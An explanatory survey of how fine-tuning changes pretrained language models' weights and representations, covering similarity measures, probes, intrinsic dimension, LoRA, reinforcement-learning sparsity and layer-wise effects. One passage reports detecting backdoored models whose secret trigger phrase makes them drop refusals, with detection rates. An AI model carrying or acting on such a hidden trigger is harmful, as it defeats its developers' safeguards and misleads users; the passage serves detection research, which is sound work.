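# How fine-tuning changes a pretrained language model's weights and representations, and when small-data fine-tuning overfits

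## What is fine-tuning, and how do researchers measure what it changes?

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a pretrained language model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a firm that wants to sort customer emails by topic can take a model that has already learned the regularities of English from billions of words and train it a little further on a few thousand sorted emails to get a usable classifier. According to Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuning became the mainstream way to adapt language models after 2018. The generative models behind today's chat assistants also go through a version called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the training data are example prompts and responses.

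Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. After several layers, the vector for "bank" in "river bank" differs from the one in "bank loan". The vector that a layer produces for a token or a text is called a representation, and the adjustable numbers inside the layers are called weights. Layers near the input are called bottom layers, and those near the output are called top layers.

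Much of the detailed evidence on fine-tuning comes from studies of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors that a classifier can use. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe a base version with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights, and a large version with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights. Researchers use these models partly because they are tiny by current standards, so a laboratory can fine-tune them hundreds of times.

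Pretraining gives the weights their starting values, and it needs no human labels. A generative model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large whenever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. BERT's main pretraining task was a fill-in-the-blank version: the training code picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The text came to about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Labelled datasets are minute by comparison, and Qiu and colleagues point out that large networks trained on them from scratch tend to fit the examples without generalising. That is why earlier neural models for language mostly had only one to three layers.

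### The standard recipe

To fine-tune an encoder as a classifier, a researcher adds one new output layer. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the top layer's vector for that token, $c$, represents the whole text. The new layer is a matrix $W$ with one row per label, and the predicted probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(Wc)$. With two labels and vectors of 768 numbers, $W$ adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million pretrained ones. Training then updates all the weights together. This is called vanilla fine-tuning when there is no extra task, extra training stage or penalty on the weights.

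A generative model needs no new layer, because its output layer already assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps using the next-token loss, now on the example responses.

At each training step, the code computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls how far the weights move, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, three epochs, and learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005. With the same batch size and number of epochs, the amount of training varies greatly with the size of the dataset. A dataset of 2,500 examples gives fewer than 240 updates, while one of 393,000 gives nearly 37,000.

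The training loss is the average loss on the examples used for training. People care more about held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. A model overfits when it fits the training examples in ways that do not carry over to unseen ones, though researchers use the word "overfitting" in at least three senses. Results also depend on the random seed, the number that sets the random parts of a run, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of the new output layer. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times with different seeds and kept the run that did best on the development set, a held-out set used to choose between runs.

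### Three small datasets and a large one

Most of the small-data evidence comes from GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. They included tasks with little training data to favour models that apply knowledge learned elsewhere. Four of the nine tasks matter most for what follows. The last column gives the scores Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-large.

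| Dataset | Question | Training examples | Always guessing the commonest label | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the first sentence imply the second? | about 2,500 | about 50% accuracy | 70.1% accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | about 3,700 | 68% accuracy, F1 of about 81 | F1 of 89.3 |
| CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | about 8,500 | Matthews correlation of 0 | 60.5 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) |
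| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | about 393,000 | about 33% accuracy | 86.7% accuracy |

The guessing column gives a baseline for judging each score. On MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answers "yes" every time gets an F1 score of about 81. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true paraphrases it finds. A fine-tuned model with an F1 of 82 has therefore learned almost nothing. CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation, avoids this problem by giving uninformed guessing a score of zero. RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, but MNLI has about 157 times as much data, so the pair is well suited to testing whether training on a big dataset first helps with a small one.

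### Measuring the weights

The most direct way to see what fine-tuning did is to subtract. The weight change $\Delta W$ is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, and its L2 distance is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a whole layer, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pool this over several matrices:

$$\Delta\mathcal{W}^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \lVert W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}} \rVert_F^2}.$$

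An absolute distance is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights were before fine-tuning. If two layers both move by 1, and the weights of one have a norm (overall length) of 50 while the other's have a norm of 5, the relative changes are 2% and 20%. Dividing each distance by the pretrained norm gives the relative change, which can rank the layers differently. The result also depends on which weights are included. Zhao and colleagues count the four attention matrices in each layer but leave out the feed-forward network, which in a BERT layer has twice as many weights as those four matrices combined.

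A deeper problem is that weights can move a long way without changing the model's behaviour at all. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) gives the standard example. Multiplying the vectors going into a layer by any invertible matrix $A$, and that layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, leaves the output unchanged. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a perfect cancellation, but partial ones are possible, and an L2 distance cannot detect them.

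### Measuring the representations

The alternative is to run the same texts through both models and compare the vectors that come out. The simplest score is the cosine similarity between a text's vector $u$ before fine-tuning and its vector $v$ after:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because it ignores length, Zhao and colleagues pair it with the mean shift, the distance between the average vectors before and after fine-tuning. Both measures depend on the coordinate axes staying the same, which is a fair assumption for light fine-tuning but an unrealistic one for two models trained separately.

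Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, doesn't need the two models' axes to match, because it compares vectors only within each model. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, about 12.5 million numbers, first in the pretrained model and then in the fine-tuned one. It then took the Pearson correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that fine-tuning kept the pairs in the same order of similarity and kept the gaps between their similarities in the same proportions.

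Centered kernel alignment (CKA) rests on the same idea but uses dot products, so long vectors count for more. Put the vectors for $n$ texts in the rows of a matrix $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, subtract each column's mean, and linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It is related to RSA, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows one case where the link is exact. The paper derives a close relative of CKA that is proportional to the distance between two centred tables of squared Euclidean distances, the kind of table RSA compares.

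Rotating all the vectors, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and Kornblith and colleagues chose this on purpose. They proved that any score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many coordinates as there are examples. Such a score would be useless with 768-number vectors and 500 texts. They also trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starts and checked whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA got this right 99.3% of the time, while scores based on canonical correlation, an older technique, managed between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformers, every score passed the check and one of the older ones did slightly better than linear CKA, so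 the case for CKA is weaker for language models than for the image network.

The usual way of computing CKA inflates scores on small samples, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stress that the corrected version matters most when there are fewer examples than coordinates, which is common with small datasets. Scores from different studies are also not interchangeable, because they used different tokens. Merchant and colleagues sampled individual tokens, and Zhao and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used only the special token that feeds the classifier, where one would expect fine-tuning to have the largest effect.

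### Probes

A probe tests whether the representations hold a particular piece of information. The researcher freezes the model, feeds its vectors to a small classifier, and trains only the classifier, for instance to identify each word's part of speech. If the probe does as well after fine-tuning as before, the information is still there. One of the probes Merchant and colleagues used tests whether distances between word vectors reflect grammatical structure. It learns a matrix $B$ such that $\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, matches the number of steps between those words in the sentence's parse tree.

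A probe can learn a good deal by itself. In tests by Merchant and colleagues, a part-of-speech probe scored an F1 of 97.5 on BERT, but it still scored 83.9 on an untrained BERT with random weights. The useful measure is therefore how far a probe's score exceeds a baseline like that one. Another method, DirectProbe, searches for the label clusters directly instead of training a classifier. A good probe score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Merchant and colleagues found grammatical information largely intact in fine-tuned models, although earlier work had shown such models relying on shortcuts like word overlap.

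### When the measures disagree

Klabunde and colleagues use a 90-degree rotation to illustrate why representations are difficult to compare. Suppose a model represents two positive film reviews as (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two negative ones as (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The output layer adds the two coordinates and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero, so it classifies all four reviews correctly.

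A 90-degree rotation moves each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The positive reviews land on (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), and the negative ones on (1, −2) and (2, −1). Each vector is now perpendicular to its original, so the cosine similarity between the two is 0. If a change in a linear layer's weights had produced the rotation, those weights would have moved by 141% of their own norm. But the points keep their positions relative to one another. The cosine similarity between the two positive reviews is still 0.8, and the similarities between all other pairs are also unchanged, so RSA is exactly 1. The numerator and denominator of the CKA formula are both 328, so CKA is also 1. A retrained probe classifies all four reviews correctly with the rule "positive if $y - x$ is above zero", but the old output layer gets two of them wrong.

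The opposite can also happen. Stretching the original points tenfold along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which has nothing to do with the label, moves the positive reviews to (6.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 6.5), and the negative ones to (−6.5, 3.5) and (3.5, −6.5). Their coordinates still sum to 3 and −3, so the old output layer classifies every review correctly, even though RSA and CKA drop sharply.

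| Measure | After the rotation | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, old vector to new | 0 | 0.58 |
| RSA (cosine) | 1 | −0.33 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.20 |
| Old output layer, correct answers | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Retrained probe, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The problem illustrated by the stretch also occurs outside the toy example. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. Whether RSA is unaffected by rotation depends on how it compares points. The version above uses cosine similarity, which rotation doesn't change. With Pearson correlation, which Klabunde and colleagues list as the original choice, the rotation changes the similarity of the two positive reviews from −1 to +1, so RSA detects the rotation.

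### Freezing, removing and swapping layers

Researchers test whether a change matters by intervening on the model and measuring the effect on its accuracy, because none of these scores measures task performance.

Researchers can test which layers need to change for a task by freezing some of them. Merchant and colleagues held the bottom $k$ layers at their pretrained weights, fine-tuned the rest, and repeated this for larger and larger $k$. If accuracy holds up with eight layers frozen, the task does not require those eight to change. The test doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning does, because those layers may well change when left free, and the layers above may be compensating for the freeze. A related test removes the top few layers and attaches the output layer lower down.

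Swapping exchanges layers between two finished models. Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the pretrained model with those at the same depth in an SFT model, did the reverse, and measured performance each time. This comes closest to measuring what a given block's changes contribute. But layers adapt to their neighbours, and a transplanted block receives vectors from layers it never trained with. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the block's own changes were important, or only that the block works poorly with the layers around it.

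How much fine-tuning changes a model and whether the change matters for the task are separate questions that need separate evidence. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ somewhere, unless the difference comes entirely from the final layer, but models with different representations can still give the same outputs. Merchant and colleagues make the same point about their RSA results, which is why they also ran the freezing tests.

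Phang and colleagues found that layers can change a lot during fine-tuning without contributing much to accuracy. In their fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the top layers' representations were very different from those of any layer in the pretrained model, as measured by CKA. But when they removed the top four layers from a model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, without retraining it, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%.

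## How far do the weights move, and what form does the change take?

Fine-tuning usually moves an encoder's weights only a short distance from their pretrained values. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks with the standard recipe and compared its attention matrices before and after. They measured the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights, and the angular distance, which is the angle between them as a fraction of 180 degrees.

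| Weights compared | L1 distance | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two random starting points | 17 to 20 | 0.500 |
| A random starting point and pretrained BERT | about 41 | 0.500 |
| Pretrained BERT and fine-tuned BERT | 0.1 to 3.3 | 0.001 to 0.027 |

Two unrelated sets of weights are perpendicular, which gives an angular distance of 0.5. Fine-tuning on RTE, which took the fewest updates, produced the smallest distances, and fine-tuning on MNLI, which took the most, produced the largest. An angular distance of 0.027 is about 4.9 degrees, and turning a vector that far requires changing it by at least 8.5% of its length. The same calculation for RTE gives about 0.3%.

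Across the eight tasks, the distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of updates, as it does in a random walk, where many steps cancel out. However, this compares different tasks rather than stages of one run, so differences in task difficulty could also contribute.

The small change is still essential. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang froze the pretrained weights and trained only the new output layer on MRPC, the model labeled every pair of sentences a paraphrase and got an F1 of 81.2. Updating all the weights for only 345 steps raised the F1 to 89.4.

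### Why a small change can have a large effect

Let $f(\theta)$ be one of the model's output scores on some text, for instance the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". If fine-tuning adds a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$, calculus gives the first-order expansion

$$f(\theta + \Delta) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \Delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ lists how strongly the score responds to each weight, and the dot product adds up the effects of the individual changes. With 110 million weights, that sum can be large even when every term is tiny, as long as most of the changes push the score the same way. Suppose the gradient entries average 0.01 in size and each weight moves by 0.00001 in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by 110,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 11, enough to take a two-label classifier from 50% confidence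 to 99.998%. If each weight moved by the same amount in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.001.

The expansion also predicts how training on one example affects another. A step of plain gradient descent on example $x'$ moves the weights by $-\eta \chi \nabla f(x')$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. Substituting this for $\Delta$, the score on a different example $x$ changes by about

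$$-\eta \, \chi \, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x').$$

The dot product of the two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures the similarity between two examples. When their gradients align, training on one changes the other's score a lot. If the expansion stays accurate and the gradients barely change during training, fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the pretrained model's gradients.

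This first-order picture holds for some tasks. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on RoBERTa-base with 14 tasks and 16 or 64 examples per label. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, so that a film review might end with "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible". The kernel alone consistently solved 12 of the tasks about as well as fine-tuning did, and in 8 of those fine-tuning also followed the first-order picture. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% on the SST-2 film reviews, against 89.0% for fine-tuning, but only 56.0% against 80.3% on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type.

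How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended largely on the prompt. TREC's prompt was only a colon, and on some other tasks removing the prompt widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from 3 points to as much as 16. Malladi and colleagues assume in their theory that a wide enough pretrained model could already nearly solve the task given the right prompt, so fine-tuning needs only a slight adjustment. The theory doesn't cover the standard BERT recipe, which most of the small-data studies used, because its randomly initialised output layer violates that assumption. The count of eight also depends on cut-offs that the researchers chose by hand, such as accepting the expansion if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

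### How many numbers does a task need?

Vanilla fine-tuning adjusts every weight, but a task may need far fewer adjustable numbers than that. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few in four steps:

1. Freeze the $D$ pretrained weights, $\theta_0$.
2. Choose a much smaller number $d$, and draw a random, fixed projection $P$ that turns any list of $d$ numbers into a list of $D$.
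3. Set the model's weights to $\theta_0 + Pz$ and train only $z$, a list of $d$ numbers. Every entry of $z$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model.
4. Repeat with different values of $d$ to find the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

The result is the task's intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$. An ordinary random matrix with $d = 1{,}000$ would take up 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-large, so the experiments used a structured random transform that needs little memory. The version that worked best used some of the $d$ numbers to learn a scaling factor for each layer. The table gives that version's results for MRPC and for QQP, a dataset of about 363,000 question pairs labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing.

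| Model | $d_{90}$ on MRPC | $d_{90}$ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

Anyone who already has RoBERTa-large can store a passable paraphrase detector as 207 numbers and a random seed, which take up less than a kilobyte. The threshold for success is lenient, at 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy on MRPC, the target is 81%, while always answering "yes" gets 68%. The 207 numbers would then account for about three-fifths of the improvement over always answering "yes". However, random projections are a crude way to search, so fewer than 207 numbers would probably be enough.

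Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on MRPC across a wider range of models, but those models also differed in their pretraining data and methods. In a more controlled experiment, they pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ every 10,000 updates. $d_{90}$ fell steadily on six tasks, even though pretraining used no labelled data from those tasks.

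They then drew a generalisation bound from these small numbers. For a model trained through $d$ numbers on $m$ examples, with high probability,

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right).$$

The bound does not include the number of weights in the full model. For BERT-base on MRPC, setting $d$ to all 110 million weights would make the square root about 172, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Using BERT-base's intrinsic dimension, $d = 1{,}608$, gives 0.66, and using RoBERTa-large's gives 0.24. The $O$ hides a constant, so these values are not guarantees, but they show how a small intrinsic dimension could help explain the success of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

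The bound covers only models trained inside the random subspace, as Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning can leave that subspace, and nobody had shown that it stays in a comparable one. At $d_{90}$, the bound also describes a model with lower accuracy than the fully fine-tuned one. The experiments show that a compact solution exists near the pretrained weights, but not that ordinary fine-tuning finds it. They also found that pretraining checkpoints with a lower $d_{90}$ had higher held-out accuracy and a smaller gap between training and held-out accuracy, but longer pretraining could have improved all three separately.

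### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) puts a similar restriction to practical use. It freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and learns a change in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ is $m \times r$, $A$ is $r \times n$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. Training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

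Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. The intrinsic-dimension experiments adjusted only a few hundred, but they used random directions, whereas LoRA learns which directions to use.

The kernel view offers one explanation for why such a severe restriction often reduces accuracy only slightly. Malladi and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent and with a large enough rank, LoRA initially acts like a random projection of the gradients. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the kernel barely changes and training proceeds almost as it would in full fine-tuning. The argument applies only to tasks where a first-order approximation describes full fine-tuning well.

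### Is full fine-tuning also low-rank?

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave different marks on the weights even when their accuracy is almost the same. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ dominate what the matrix does. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the directions of the ten strongest parts of a fine-tuned matrix with the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. They called a direction an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity to the closest pretrained singular vector was below a chosen threshold.

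Intruder dimensions are high-ranking singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained weights. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even at cosine-similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA models had many, including versions of LLaMA2-7B trained at ranks as high as 256, though a LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. On MNLI, RoBERTa-base scored 87.45% with full fine-tuning and 87.04% with rank-8 LoRA, so similar accuracy does not imply similar changes to the weights. Intruder dimensions also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

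Geometry helps explain how fine-tuning can give a weight matrix new dominant directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every existing singular vector, so adding a strong enough component along it creates a new dominant direction. LoRA has to put its whole change into a few directions, while full fine-tuning can slightly adjust many of the old ones.

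The lack of intruders suggests that full fine-tuning keeps the main structure of $W_0$, but it doesn't show the rank of the change $\Delta W$. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured that rank in four models after full-weight training on rewards or preferences. The average was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum, so strictly speaking the changes were not low-rank. But rank counts every direction, however weak, and rounding errors alone could push it close to the maximum. A full-rank change can still have most of its effect in a few directions.

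### Reading the trained behaviour from the weight change

The leading singular vectors of $\Delta W$ can reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning, even when the training data is unavailable. If a layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by $\Delta W a$. The leading singular vectors are therefore the directions in which fine-tuning can change the output most. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. They recorded the normal range of cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors and each direction, and flagged any text that produced a similarity outside that range.

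On models with backdoors, where a secret trigger phrase makes the model drop its refusals, the method caught 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. It was less reliable on three models trained to "unlearn" a topic, where it caught 36% to 95% of the relevant queries. A backdoor is a narrow behaviour with a distinctive trigger, so it may be unusually easy to isolate.

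Zhong and Raghunathan also examined ordinary instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. The directions indicated training on mathematics, emoji use and, unexpectedly, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Because OLMo's training data are public, they could check its results against relevant examples in the data. The leading directions are clearly informative, but they don't cover everything a model learned. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

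### Does reinforcement learning change fewer weights?

In reinforcement learning, a model usually generates its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues used the term broadly, to include methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers. They compared public models before and after such training and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

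One study suggests that fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged mainly when the model trains on text it was already likely to produce. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on less familiar text left only about 7% unchanged. The study also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on their tests and ended with nearly identical weights.

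Later work traced much of this sparsity to rounding. Many laboratories store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and near 0.001 it is only 0.0000076. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated every difference up to 0.00001 as no change, so a weight near 0.001 could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected for this and studied a newer set of models. They found that reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT did (36% to 92%, against 0.6% to 18.8%), though the figures were less extreme for some models. In two versions of Qwen3-14B that were equally good at mathematics, 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8% after SFT.

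In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same BF16 value. To change that value, an update generally has to exceed about 1/256 of the weight's size. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a single update is also about 0.000003, so it usually doesn't change the BF16 value of any weight larger than about 0.0008. Training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can add up until they change the BF16 value.

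If rounding causes the sparsity, larger updates or finer number formats should reduce it, and both do. Zhu and colleagues largely eliminated it by raising the learning rate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports weak sparsity in the 32-bit weights of a 30-billion-weight model and strong sparsity after conversion to BF16. Most of the weights that seemed unchanged had therefore moved, but by too little to show up in BF16. This is compatible with the finding about familiar text, since training on such text may require only small changes, which rounding then hides.

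Reinforcement learning and SFT also differ in ways that rounding does not explain. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changed the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrices, while SFT rotated them substantially. Reinforcement learning updates also tended to avoid "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of a pretrained matrix. Separate runs from the same model changed overlapping sets of weights, even with different data and algorithms. To test whether the pretrained weights caused this overlap, the researchers rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others.

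### Can training only a few selected weights work?

Radiya-Dixit and Wang adapted BERT to new tasks by setting some of its pretrained weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained only an output layer and a mask that selected which weights to zero. On RTE, removing 1.0% of the weights gave 68.8% accuracy, against 67.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, removing 12.9% gave 81.5%, against 84.3%. When they shuffled the pretrained weights first, F1 on MRPC dropped from 91.3 to 81.2, the score for always answering "yes", so the method evidently depends on structure learned in pretraining.

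One approach is to train only the weights that matter most to the pretrained model. "Super weights" are individual weights whose removal can ruin a language model. Deleting them from the 1-billion-weight OLMo-1B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a factor of 3,663. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tried training only such weights on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions.

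| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.65% |
| 100 super weights | 25.30% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.30% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix | 64.18% |
| Rank-8 LoRA on that type of matrix | 68.7% |

Training only the super weights left the model at chance accuracy. Adding their immediate neighbours, for a total of about 36,900 weights, did not help. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights did work, so the small number of trainable weights was not the problem. One plausible reason is that much of the model depends on these few values, so changing them disrupts what it could already do.

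The experiment has two weaknesses. Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights to train by size, but deleting the largest weights had no measurable effect in five other models, so many of the 4,096 may not have been critical. They also used only one learning rate, 0.0001. A lower rate might have prevented the collapse, but training the super weights might still not have helped.

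## Which layers change most, and are they the layers that matter?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's top layers most, but the layers that change most are not always the ones that improve its performance. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 pretrained generative models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, on ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and question answering. They completed 1,059 runs and compared how far each layer's weights moved with how much the model's benchmark scores improved.

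The weights changed more towards the top of the models, but the correlation between weight change and improvement in accuracy peaked about 60% of the way up, or around layer 19 in a 32-layer model. At that depth, the correlation held for every model analysed.

A correlation across runs between a layer's movement and the accuracy gain does not measure how much that layer contributes to the gain. For example, the top layer might move by 10 units in every run, while a middle layer moves by 2 units in runs that gain little accuracy and by 4 in runs that gain a lot. Only the middle layer's movement predicts the gain, but the gain might still depend on the top layer's change in every run.

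The choice of dataset could also produce the correlation. Two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, raised scores on most benchmarks, while the FLAN collection of older language tasks lowered most of them. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as example length, which averages 397 words in UltraChat and 22 in FLAN's knowledge questions. If longer examples change the middle layers more, the change in those layers would correlate with the gains without causing them. Harada and colleagues did not freeze or swap layers, so their results cannot rule this out.

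They also found a change in the representations at about the same depth. For nearly 10,000 prompts, they estimated how many coordinates are needed to describe the local spread of the vectors in each layer. This number is also called the intrinsic dimension, but it is unrelated to the number of trainable values a task needs. Fine-tuning barely changed the number of coordinates in the lower half of the models, but increased it in the layers from about 60% depth to the output. Nine of the ten models showed this increase, all except Yi1.5-9B.

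### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared the published base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose these families because the SFT versions had not also gone through reinforcement learning or preference training. In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer, so even there the two versions arranged the texts in much the same way.

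The last fifth of the layers squeezed the representations into far fewer directions both before and after fine-tuning, which fits their role in turning an internal representation into a prediction. When Zhao and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from each layer of OLMo2-32B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was below 5% for the first 50 layers and rose above 60% within the last 14.

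In separate training runs, they also measured how far the weights moved. In OLMo2-13B, the distance was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one. These are absolute distances for the attention matrices only, so the relative change could follow a different pattern.

How large the change looks depends heavily on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B separately on several tasks and compared each token's vector before and after fine-tuning. It then passed the same vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable things, such as bullet points or the wording of a refusal.

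| Training data | Cosine similarity of | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | vectors | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| MNLI | features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | vectors | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | features | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | vectors | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | features | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

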